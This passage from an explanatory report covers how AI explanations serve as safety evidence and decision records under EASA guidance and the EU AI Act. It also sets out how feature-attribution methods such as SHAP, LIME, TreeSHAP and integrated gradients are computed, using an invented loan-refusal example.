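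If the pilot can't assess an explanation during the flight, someone has to establish beforehand that the system's explanations are sound, since an explanation could be clear, brief and well timed and still misdescribe the model. EASA's guidance is thinnest here. Under EXP-17, which is a single sentence, the developer should ensure the validity of the explanation for each output relevant to the task. EASA gives no anticipated means of compliance for this objective, whereas the objective on detail has most of a page. EASA names some candidate methods for image systems, including saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. But it presents them as illustrative and calls explainability a key area for current research, so a developer would have to choose and defend its own tests of validity.

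Two newer proposals extend this framework. In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it says contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. These specifications respond to the AI Act's section on requirements for high-risk systems, which apply to aviation through EASA's own rules. Halldale's trade magazine article *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the elements covered, and quotes EASA's plan for a second notice that will link the new framework to existing aviation regulations.

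EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where the user may be remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, reports that EASA still separates explanations for users from those for engineers and investigators, and now includes large language models. The post also describes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system takes over the human's monitoring role. Such a system could use a confidence value or a range warning directly, but would have little use for a readable explanation.

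EASA's announcement of Issue 03 mentions no new way to prove that an explanation is valid. Anyone citing an objective by number should check it against the final version.

### How explanations support a safety case

An explanation counts as safety evidence only if it supports a definite claim. Developers set out such claims in a safety case, which *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) defines as an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in its context of use. The developer divides a main claim into smaller ones until there is specific evidence for each. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar structure for a simulation of UK airspace in which AI air traffic controllers can train. It also records the assumptions behind the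 evidence, such as that an evaluation technique works, so that reviewers can challenge them. With an explanation method, the obvious assumption to challenge is that it describes the model faithfully.

Jia and colleagues build part of a safety case for a neural network that predicts when patients are ready to come off mechanical ventilation. The main claim is that the predictions are timely. Timing matters because removing the breathing tube too early can lead to an urgent reinsertion, and removing it too late prolongs the risk of complications such as pneumonia. Explanations support three of the smaller claims.

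The first of these claims concerns the training data. Jia and colleagues trained one version of the network with patients who had needed their tube reinserted within 48 hours, and another without them. The version that included them wrongly predicted that one test patient was ready to have the tube removed. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training case affected a prediction, placed three of these patients among the 15 most harmful cases for that prediction. Jia and colleagues therefore used the version trained without any of the reinsertion patients.

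They also claim that the network relies on medically sensible factors. Attributions averaged over the whole dataset rank the patient's level of sedation first and the proportion of oxygen in the supplied air second, which agrees with a published checklist and with clinicians' opinions. Their remaining claim is that the network is robust. For one patient, they generated three counterfactuals that changed the prediction from continued ventilation to readiness. The smallest changed five of the 25 inputs. They take this as a sign of robustness for that patient but acknowledge that one patient is not enough. The search may also have missed a smaller change. They conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but insufficient on their own, and that a system like this will often need clinical trials.

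*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes a routine version of this for the UK's National Health Service. Gigiu is an independent researcher, so the proposal is not NHS policy. Two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it, already require a clinical safety case and a hazard log, which records what could go wrong and how the organisation controls it. The proposal would add explanations to these documents at five checkpoints: hazard identification, validation, clinical evaluation, risk control and monitoring after release.

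A simulated early-warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how the scheme would work. Aggregated SHAP values show that the model gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to respiratory rate and blood lactate, so it might miss patients with unusual symptoms. The developers enter this problem in the hazard log, add data and retrain the model. New SHAP values show a better balance, and LIME explanations of individual predictions match what clinicians expect. Both go into the safety case, and clinicians review contrasting examples on a dashboard. After release, regular audits check whether the explanations are changing.

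The example shows where each piece of evidence belongs, but not that the model became safer. Gigiu gives no figures for missed sepsis cases before and after retraining, and better-balanced attributions can't replace them. Agreement with clinicians' expectations also partly tests plausibility rather than fidelity. A safety officer should ask for the missed-case figures as well as the explanations.

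The audits after release could be useful well beyond hospitals. If missed payments were the main cause of refusals when the lender tested its model, but income is the main cause a year later, the lender should find out why, even if it still refuses the same share of applicants. It can find out only if it has kept suitable records.

### What a decision record contains

A decision record is the stored data from which someone can reconstruct and explain a past decision. For accident investigations, EASA expects the record to show the exact sequence of inputs and outputs, and any point where communication between the system and its user broke down. That may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation. Airborne systems also need crashworthy memory that retains data for long periods without power.

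A lender can do without the crashworthy memory, but it needs much of the same information:

- **Inputs:** the exact values that reached the model, since a credit agency may later correct or delete its own data.
- **Model version:** the model itself, the code that prepares its inputs, the cut-off and any blacklist or business rule.
- **Output:** both the score and the decision.
- **Confidence:** the uncertainty estimate and the result of the input check.
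- **Explanation:** its content, the method and settings that produced it, and the baseline.
- **Random seed:** the number that fixes a program's sequence of "random" choices. An explanation method that relies on sampling can give a different answer on each run unless the seed is the same. The same is true of a model that samples its outputs, as many language models do.
- **Human action:** what the officer saw, what they decided and when.

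*Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the AI Act, recommends extending the trail back into development by assigning identifiers to the datasets and to each training run. An engineer could then trace a faulty output to the data that may have caused it.

It is easy to neglect recording what the people involved in a decision did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are insufficient where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. In the loan case, the entry "refusal upheld" could describe an officer who checked the payment history with the credit agency or one who clicked a button after four seconds.

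### Storing an explanation or recomputing it

The lender could compute and store an explanation for every decision, or wait until someone asks. Suppose it decides 100,000 applications a year and one applicant in a hundred requests an explanation. Filling in the eight-row table for everyone takes 800,000 model calls, compared with 8,000 for only those who ask. The difference hardly matters for a small model, because even at the slower speed Tolay measured, 0.14 seconds per case, explaining all 100,000 decisions would take less than four hours of computing a year. It matters far more if each explanation needs thousands of calls to a large model.

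Recomputing also lets the lender use a slower and more exact method, or one that did not exist when it made the decision. But the lender must be able to run the old model with the old settings. Jia and colleagues recommend generating new explanations whenever a model changes. That is right for a safety case about the current model, but an explanation from the new model could be wrong for a decision made by the old one.

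If the baseline changes, the applicant could receive two different explanations of one decision, even though the model and her application are the same. The average applicant scored 0.60 when the lender refused the loan. If next year's average applicant scores 0.58, an explanation that uses the new average will divide a drop of 0.28, instead of 0.30, among the three inputs.

A stored explanation avoids this problem and is the only reliable evidence of what the officer saw. Storing an explanation doesn't make it more faithful, so it may still be wrong. The lender should store every explanation that somebody received or relied on, together with the data needed to recompute it. For other explanations, storing the data alone will usually be enough. If recomputing an explanation gives a different result, the lender should keep both versions, since the officer acted on the earlier one.

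### Articles 12 and 14, and the supplier's evidence

The AI Act requires some of this record. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Like Article 13, it will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the Act's three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and letting deployers monitor the system in use.

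None of these purposes is to explain a decision to the person it affects. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified the result. A lender's logs could therefore comply with Article 12 and still lack the baseline or the explanation that the officer saw. The logs may also be deleted before an applicant complains, because Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. In the United States, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer credit applications, and the information used to evaluate them, for 25 months.

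Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article mentions interpretation tools but doesn't require an explanation with every decision. A confidence range and a warning about unfamiliar inputs would help with most of these tasks, perhaps more than a list of attributions would.

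The provider holds much of this evidence, but the lender, as deployer, owes the applicant an explanation under Article 86. *Dun & Bradstreet* involved a similar split between the phone company and the credit agency. Under Article 13, the lender receives instructions for use, which must cover how to collect and interpret the logs and, where applicable, what the system can provide to help explain its output. The article does not expressly entitle the lender to the training data, the baseline values or continued access to an old version. The full technical documentation is for the authorities. Article 25 requires a provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access, but the Act has no equivalent rule for providers and deployers.

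A lender that can only send inputs to the supplier's model and receive scores could still fill in the eight-row table and test counterfactuals, but it could not inspect the model's internal calculations, which some faster methods need. If the supplier updated the model without notice, the lender might unknowingly explain a January refusal with the June version. EASA's guidance is stronger on access and says that those entitled to the recorded data should get it promptly and completely, with the tools and documentation needed to read it. A lender can ask for similar terms in its contract, including access to each old version for as long as applicants can complain.

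### A sample record for the refused loan

The amounts, dates and version numbers below are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refused automatically, 24 November 2026, 10:14 |
| Inputs | Income €21,000; debt €9,000; three missed payments (credit agency file of 23 November) |
| Model and rules | Model 4.2; input code 1.8; approve above 0.50; no blacklist match |
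| Output | Score 0.30 |
| Confidence | 0.26 to 0.34 across 20 retrained versions; all refuse |
| Input check | Passed: each value and the combination lie within the tested range |
| Baseline | Income €32,000; debt €5,000; one missed payment; score 0.60 |
| Explanation | Scores for all eight combinations; average income and payment record together would score 0.55 |
| Random seed | None: neither the score nor the explanation used sampling |
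| Sent to the applicant | Letter of 24 November, with the 0.55 counterfactual |
| Human action | None before the refusal. On 2 December, officer 27 viewed the score, its range and all eight combinations, confirmed the missed payments with the agency and upheld the refusal |

A lender that bought the model can fill in the lines on the inputs, the letter and the officer's review from its own files, but it must get the version number, the retrained scores and the tested range from the supplier. The lender should collect these when it makes the decision, because the supplier may have replaced version 4.2 by the time the applicant complains.

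## How are feature attributions computed, and why are some slow?

The lender's decision record contains the refused applicant's score for all eight combinations of real and average inputs. A feature attribution has to condense these scores into three numbers that together account for the whole fall from 0.60 to 0.30. A person can work this out on paper for three inputs, but with 20 or more there are so many combinations that most attribution methods avoid scoring most of them.

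### The Shapley value

Income lowers the applicant's score by 0.10, 0.12 or 0.15, depending on which of her other values are already in place. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, handles this by averaging. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes it in terms of orderings. The calculation starts from the baseline, reveals the real inputs to the model one at a time, and records how far each one moves the score. It then averages each input's effect over every possible order, of which there are six for three inputs.

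| Order | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, D, M | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| I, M, D | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.13 |
| D, I, M | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| D, M, I | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| M, I, D | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| M, D, I | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| **Average** | **−0.115** | **−0.055** | **−0.130** |

The three averages add up to −0.30, as they should.

Different orders often repeat the same comparison. When income comes last, for instance, the score always falls from 0.40 to 0.30, whichever of the other inputs came first. The usual formula groups such repeats together:

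$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before input $i$. For income, the formula gives

$$\tfrac13(0.48-0.60)+\tfrac16(0.40-0.55)+\tfrac16(0.35-0.45)+\tfrac13(0.30-0.40)=-0.115.$$

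*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and gave the main argument for using this formula. It proved that the formula gives the only additive attribution with three properties: the numbers add up to the score being explained, an absent input gets zero, and an input's number never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. But the theorem takes the scores $v(S)$ as given, so it can't justify comparing the applicant with an average person rather than with someone else.

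An average income would have gained the applicant 0.10, the difference between 0.30 and 0.40. She could easily misread the −0.115 as this amount, but the Shapley value also averages in the effect of income for people with less debt or fewer missed payments than she has.

### The cost of an exact answer

Each extra input doubles the number of combinations, so $n$ inputs have $2^n$. With 20 inputs, one explanation needs 1,048,576 model calls, which take about 35 minutes at 2 milliseconds each without batching. With 30 inputs, it takes about 25 days.

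These figures assume a single baseline. Lenders may prefer to compare the applicant with a group of real people, but then the model has to score every combination once for each person in the group. A group of 100 would increase the 35 minutes to about 58 hours.

An exact calculation is reasonable for any kind of model with few inputs. For models with more inputs, a lender can estimate the values from a sample of input combinations or use a method based on the model's internal structure.

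### Sampling the combinations

Permutation sampling averages over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. Each order needs $n+1$ scores, but every order shares the first score (all inputs at their averages) and the last (all inputs at their real values). A hundred orders of 20 inputs therefore take 1,902 calls, or about 3.8 seconds.

A small sample of orders can give the wrong shares. If the lender had drawn only the order I, D, M, it would have reported −0.12 for income and −0.10 for missed payments, which reverses their true ranking. The total would still have been exactly −0.30, because every order divides up the whole fall, so a correct total is no evidence that the shares are right.

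Running each order backwards as well makes the estimates much more accurate. The order I, D, M and its reverse average to −0.110, −0.065 and −0.125. In the loan case, averaging an order with its reverse reduces the largest error in any attribution from 0.035 to at most 0.01.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, draws subsets of inputs instead of orders. For each subset, it gives those inputs the applicant's values, fills in the others from the baseline and runs the model. In the loan case, using her income alone changes the score by −0.12, so income's number should be close to −0.12. Using her income and debt together changes the score by −0.20, so those two numbers should add up to about −0.20. No three numbers can satisfy all such conditions, so KernelSHAP looks for the best compromise by weighted regression:

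$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{S} w(|S|)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

It also requires the numbers to add up to the whole change in score. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns exactly the Shapley values when it uses these weights and includes every subset. The weights favour very small and very large subsets. With 20 inputs, a subset of one gets almost 49,000 times the weight of a subset of ten.

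KernelSHAP's regression makes better use of each model call than permutation sampling does, because every score helps to determine the estimates for all the inputs. In permutation sampling, a score affects the estimates for at most two inputs, the one just added and the one added next.

KernelSHAP calls the model once for every pairing of a subset with a baseline row. With 2,000 subsets and one baseline row, the 20-input model needs 2,000 calls, which take 4 seconds. With 100 baseline rows, it needs 200,000 calls, which take nearly 7 minutes. If KernelSHAP is unexpectedly slow, the number of baseline rows is the first thing to check.

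### LIME and its choice of neighbourhood

LIME also changes the inputs at random, runs the model and fits a simple formula to the results. It solves

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),$$

where $f$ is the model, $g$ is the simple formula and $z$ is a changed version of the input. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for versions that resemble the original, and the penalty $\Omega$ favours formulas with few inputs. LIME needs one model call for each changed version.

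The user chooses how quickly the weight falls with distance, and this choice affects the answer. The table shows two fits to the eight loan scores, both without the penalty. In the middle row, each input that has its average value halves the weight.

| Weighting of the eight rows | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | −0.1175 | −0.0575 | −0.1325 | −0.3075 |
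| Halved for each average input | −0.113 | −0.057 | −0.123 | −0.293 |
| Shapley values | −0.115 | −0.055 | −0.130 | −0.300 |

All three give the same ranking, but neither LIME fit accounts for exactly 0.30. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb, since any choice that doesn't reproduce the Shapley values must lose at least one of their properties. That matters if the lender wants the whole fall in score divided among the features, but less so if it only wants to know how the model behaves near this applicant, which is the purpose of LIME's weighting. LIME's results can also vary considerably from run to run when the sample is too small. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) mentions this problem when discussing possible extensions of its own methods.

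### How quickly the sampling error shrinks

For KernelSHAP and similar methods, the typical error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of calls, so halving the error takes about four times as many calls. Suppose a larger version of the loan model gave this applicant the same attributions, and 500 calls left each of them off by about 0.02. The attributions for missed payments and income differ by only 0.015, so the lender couldn't be confident which counted more. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 2,000 calls, and reducing it to 0.005 would take about 8,000.

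*Improving KernelSHAP* provides confidence intervals for the attributions and a test for convergence, so the program can stop when the estimates are precise enough, without anyone having to guess the number of samples in advance. A lender that has to name the principal reasons for a refusal could continue sampling until the intervals for its leading factors no longer overlap. If the true values are nearly equal, that could take a very long time, and reporting a tie would be more honest.

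The choice of subsets matters as well as their number. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, found a better way to draw them. A leverage score measures how much one row of data can influence a regression, and it is often a good guide to which rows to sample. Calculating the scores for $2^n$ rows would defeat the purpose, but Musco and Witter proved that they follow a simple formula:

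$$\ell_S = \binom{n}{|S|}^{-1}$$

The program therefore picks a subset size from 1 to $n-1$ with equal probability, and then picks any subset of that size. For a model with 20 inputs, ordinary KernelSHAP would draw one-input subsets about five times as often as ten-input subsets.

Musco and Witter proved that their method, Leverage SHAP, gets close to the best possible regression fit with a number of calls that, for a fixed accuracy, grows roughly as $n\log n$. Going from 20 inputs to 40 multiplies $n\log n$ by only about 2.5, compared with more than a million for $2^n$. The guarantee covers the attributions as a group, so a small one, such as the attribution for debt, could still be wrong by a large percentage.

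In Musco and Witter's experiments on eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the widely used SHAP software library. On census income data, with ten model calls per input, the typical error as a share of the overall size of the attributions was about 24% for basic KernelSHAP, 10% for the optimised version and 6% for Leverage SHAP. Much of the improvement from 24% to 10% comes from paired sampling, which means that whenever the program draws a subset of the inputs, it also draws the subset of all the others. Musco and Witter used tree models throughout because they could calculate the true Shapley values quickly.

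*Adalina* (2026) questions whether giving every subset size an equal chance is best. For its own version of the regression estimator, the optimal chance of drawing size $s$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(n-s)}$, a compromise between KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP. With 20 inputs, this would make size one about 2.3 times as likely to be drawn as size ten.

Researchers knew for years that paired sampling worked, but had only a limited explanation of why. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved in *PolySHAP* that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives the same answer as a regression that also includes every interaction between two inputs, so the user accounts for those interactions without the extra computation. In the loan case, this leaves out only a three-way interaction worth 0.03, which is why an order and its reverse came so close to the exact values.

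*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) extended this explanation by showing that Shapley values depend only on the differences between each subset's score and its complement's. For the loan applicant, the differences are −0.30 between all inputs and none, 0.08 between income alone and the other two, 0.20 for debt alone and 0.05 for missed payments alone. These four numbers are enough to calculate all three attributions. The paper's method, OddSHAP, fits a richer formula to the differences alone. The table gives its average squared error with about 100 calls per input; errors are comparable only within a row.

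| Task | Inputs | Calls | Permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (neural network) | 14 | 1,440 | 0.00062 | 0.000077 | 0.000046 |
| Breast cancer data | 30 | 2,281 | 0.00011 | 0.000032 | 0.0000042 |
| US health survey | 79 | 5,864 | 0.0035 | 0.00062 | 0.000058 |

An exact calculation that didn't use the health survey model's structure would need about $6 \times 10^{23}$ calls to the model. At 2 milliseconds a call, the sample takes under 12 seconds, plus the time to fit the formula. OddSHAP had the best average rank over eight tasks, though another method, RegressionMSR, did slightly better on the film reviews.

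### Using the structure of decision trees

A decision tree sends each case down one path of yes-or-no splits to a leaf, and a tree ensemble adds up or averages the leaf values from many trees. TreeSHAP uses this structure to calculate Shapley values without calling the model. It needs the splits, the leaf values and, in its most common version, the number of training cases that passed through each branch.

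Suppose a decision tree splits first on whether income is below €25,000 and then on debt. To compute the score when income is known to be below €25,000 but debt is unknown, TreeSHAP follows the low-income branch and then both debt branches, weighting each by its share of the training cases. It tracks the effects of all possible subsets of features together as it moves through the tree, so it doesn't have to list them.

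For one case, the running time grows in proportion to

$$T \times L \times D^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the number of leaves per tree and $D$ the maximum depth. The number of inputs doesn't appear, but depth can be very expensive, since it also increases the number of leaves. A full tree of depth 6 has 64 leaves and one of depth 12 has 4,096, so doubling the depth multiplies the work by 256.

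TreeSHAP's running time varies widely between models. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) reports that, on census data, TreeSHAP explained predictions for 1,000 people in 0.004 seconds for a model of 10 shallow trees and in 7.8 seconds for a model of 1,000 trees of depth 16. It took 52 seconds for a model of 10,000 trees that classified pictures of clothing. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports that TreeSHAP took between 27 milliseconds and 1.7 seconds per case on text classifiers.

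TreeSHAP can also lose accuracy in very deep trees, because it subtracts large numbers that almost cancel, which magnifies rounding errors. In a test by Wettenstein and colleagues, it became unstable beyond depth 32. Their replacement avoids this problem by averaging differently. It gives each of the other inputs the applicant's value with probability $p$ and calculates the average effect of income. The Shapley value is the average of that effect over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1. In the loan case, two well-chosen values of $p$ are enough. The effect of income is −0.1208 at $p=0.211$ and −0.1092 at $p=0.789$, which average to exactly −0.115. Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight values give results as accurate as the computer's precision allows, even for deep trees. On an ordinary processor, their method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP.

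The branch counts in ordinary TreeSHAP can bias its results. In the example above, only people with low incomes reach the question about debt, so the method estimates missing debt from low earners instead of from all applicants. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, consider it more accurate to fill in missing inputs from a separate set of baseline rows. This used to be too slow for large datasets. For one with about 3 million cases to explain, 4.9 million baseline rows and 127 inputs, they estimate that the original algorithm would have taken eight years. Theirs took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor, because it groups baseline rows that behave the same way at a given leaf instead of comparing every case with every row. A lender that uses trees of moderate depth therefore now has little reason to use the branch counts.

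### Following gradients through a neural network

A neural network's forward pass calculates the score, and a backward pass calculates gradients, which show how much the score would change if any one input changed slightly. One backward pass gives the gradients for every input, so attribution methods that use gradients can be fast even for an image with a million pixels. They require access to the network, or at least to a service that returns gradients.

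A gradient at the applicant's own values can be misleading. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of the function $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$, which rises steeply and then levels off. The function rises by 0.993 between the baseline $x=0$ and the input $x=1$, but its gradient at $x=1$ is only 0.034, so a method that used only that gradient would assign the input little importance.

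Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A computer approximates the integral in $K$ steps, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass. For Sarpong and Commey's function, measuring the gradient in the middle of each step gives 0.410 with one step, 0.953 with five, 0.983 with ten and 0.993 with fifty. More irregular functions need more steps. The attributions should add up to the difference between the two scores, so the user can compare their sum with that difference and increase $K$ if they don't match.

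If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one, a common rule of thumb, 50 steps take about 0.3 seconds for a network with a 2-millisecond forward pass, compared with 35 minutes for exact Shapley values with 20 inputs. But the two methods measure slightly different things. Integrated gradients depends on the scores for applicants partway between the average one and the real one, which the loan table doesn't contain. It also doesn't work for decision trees, because their scores change in jumps and have a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

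Grad-CAM is a method for image networks. Such networks contain convolutional layers, which produce a set of small grids called feature maps, each showing where in the image a certain pattern appears. Grad-CAM takes the last of these layers and averages the gradient of the score over each map to get a weight $\alpha_k$. It then adds up the weighted maps:

$$L = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

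ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Suppose one map has the value 4 in the top left corner and a weight of 0.5, and another has the value 2 in the bottom right and a weight of −1. The sum is 2 in the top left and −2 in the bottom right, but the heatmap shows only the top left, so the evidence against the classification is lost. The heatmap is also coarse because the last maps are much smaller than the image. Its values don't add up to the score.

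Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and a backward pass that can stop at the last convolutional layer. Sarpong and Commey also describe variants of it. HiResCAM leaves out the averaging step because that step can make Grad-CAM misrepresent the prediction. Score-CAM uses no gradients but needs a forward pass for each feature map, so a layer with 512 maps would take 512 extra passes.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit passes its share back to the units that fed it, usually in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a share of 3, and received 4 from one source and 2 from another, it passes back 2 and 1. One common rule is

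$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}+\epsilon}\,R_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$, and $R$ is the share of the score. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by something close to zero when positive and negative contributions cancel.

The method needs every layer's weights and outputs, but only one forward pass and one backward pass. Someone also has to choose a rule for each type of layer. According to Sarpong and Commey, a mixture of rules tends to describe networks better than any single rule, but certain rules can give a share of the score to an input that has no effect on it. They also note that in a simple kind of network without constant terms, the rule above makes each input's share equal to the input multiplied by its gradient. The method would then have the same weakness as a single gradient where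 the score levels off.

### When exact Shapley values are feasible

Whether there is a shortcut depends on the type of model and on how the method fills in missing inputs. Linear models are the easiest case, because the Shapley values follow directly from the weights. For independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee give the formula

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i]),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[x_i]$ is the average value of the input. If a lender's linear model had a weight of −0.4 for each missed payment, an applicant with three instead of the average one would get −0.8.

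*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves more generally that, when the inputs are independent, calculating SHAP values is exactly as hard as calculating the model's average output over all possible inputs. For a linear model, the average output is the output for the average input. Logistic regression applies an S-shaped curve to a weighted sum, and no efficient method is known for averaging the result in general. People often choose logistic regression because it is easy to read, but its Shapley values can be hard to compute. A lender can avoid this problem by using the linear formula to explain the weighted sum before the curve is applied, although the attributions will then not be in units of probability.

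*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) shows that SHAP scores can also be calculated efficiently for a family of logical circuits that includes decision trees. It proves that for some other models, even a good approximation cannot be computed efficiently. This is consistent with the success of sampling because the hardness results concern errors relative to each individual value, while Musco and Witter's guarantee limits the overall error.

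Nadel and Wettenstein describe the problem for neural networks as #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known fast algorithm. Special structure in a model can make the problem easier. The OddSHAP paper lists exact methods for graph neural networks and for Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model. For an ordinary neural network with many inputs, the practical options are sampling and gradient-based methods.

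Much of this theory concerns a version of SHAP that many people don't use. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) points out that earlier proofs mainly treated the conditional version, which fills in missing inputs with values drawn from people who share the known ones. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP typically fill them in independently of the known ones, and a proof that the conditional version is hard to compute doesn't show that this version is hard too.

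### How the baseline changes the answer

The lender compared the refused applicant with an average one, but it could have compared her with someone else. The next table uses scores from the original loan table and changes only the person she is compared with.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 0.60 | −0.115 | −0.055 | −0.130 | −0.30 |
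| Average, but with her debt | 0.55 | −0.125 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.25 |
| Average, but with her missed payments | 0.45 | −0.100 | −0.050 | 0 | −0.15 |

Missed payments rank first in the top row, tie with income in the middle row and contribute nothing in the bottom row. All nine attributions are exact, so more computing power would not help in choosing which row to report. The bottom row would explain the refusal poorly because its baseline applicant, who scored 0.45, would also have been refused. The average applicant is a sensible baseline for a question such as "why was I refused when most people are accepted?"

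The choice of baseline can even reverse the sign of an attribution. The applicant's income of €21,000 counts against her when the baseline is the average of €32,000, but it would probably count in her favour if the baseline were €15,000. Integrated gradients scales each pixel's attribution by its difference from the baseline, so a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, even if the network relies on those pixels to recognise a tumour.

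Averaging over many baseline rows makes the result depend less on one arbitrary person. Because Shapley values are additive, the result is the average of the separate explanations. Using the top two rows of the table as an equally weighted group gives attributions of −0.120 for income, −0.0275 for debt and −0.1275 for missed payments. The lender still has to decide who belongs in the group, for instance all applicants or only those it accepted.

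The lender also has to decide whether to preserve the connections between inputs when filling them in. Filling them in independently can produce unlikely applicants, such as someone with a very low income and an enormous mortgage, whose scores may be meaningless. The conditional version avoids this by using only realistic combinations, but it can attribute part of the score to inputs that the model never uses. If the lender's files included employment stability but the model didn't use it, knowing that an applicant had an unstable job would still lower her expected income and therefore her expected score, so employment stability would receive a negative attribution. For a letter that must describe the procedure applied to her data, filling in the inputs independently is safer, provided the lender checks that the combinations aren't too unrealistic.

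Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes attributions also report such choices. They argue that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only if both methods used the same baseline and filled in inputs the same way.

### What each method needs

The first four methods in the table need only the model's scores, so a lender can use them on a model it has bought. The others need the model's structure or gradients. Here $n$ is the number of inputs, $B$ the number of baseline rows, $r$ the number of orders, $m$ the number of sampled subsets or changed inputs, and $K$ the number of steps. "Random" refers only to randomness in the method itself, because choosing baseline rows at random adds variation to any of the methods.

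| Method | Access | Cost of one explanation | Random? | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Shapley calculation | Scores only | $2^n \times B$ calls | No | Yes, for the chosen baseline |
| Permutation sampling | Scores only | About $r(n-1) \times B$ calls | Yes | Approaches the Shapley values |
| KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP | Scores only | $m \times B$ calls | Yes, unless it uses every subset | Approaches the Shapley values |
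| LIME | Scores only | $m$ calls | Yes | No; depends on the weighting |
| TreeSHAP | Splits, leaf values and branch counts | No calls; work grows with $TLD^2$ | No | Yes, apart from rounding, for its way of filling in inputs |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients for the inputs | $K$ forward and $K$ backward passes per baseline | No | Approaches its own definition, not the Shapley values |
| Grad-CAM | Last convolutional layer and its gradients | One forward and one partial backward pass | No | No; shows regions only |
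| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Weights and outputs of every layer | One forward and one backward pass | No | No; depends on the rules |

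## How are counterfactuals and guaranteed reasons found, and at what cost?

A counterfactual shows what would have got the loan applicant her loan, which an attribution doesn't, since it only divides her low score among the inputs. A sufficient reason is a set of inputs that was enough to get her refused, whatever the other inputs had been. Finding either one takes a search, which can last from a few milliseconds to several hours.

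### Searching for the nearest approval

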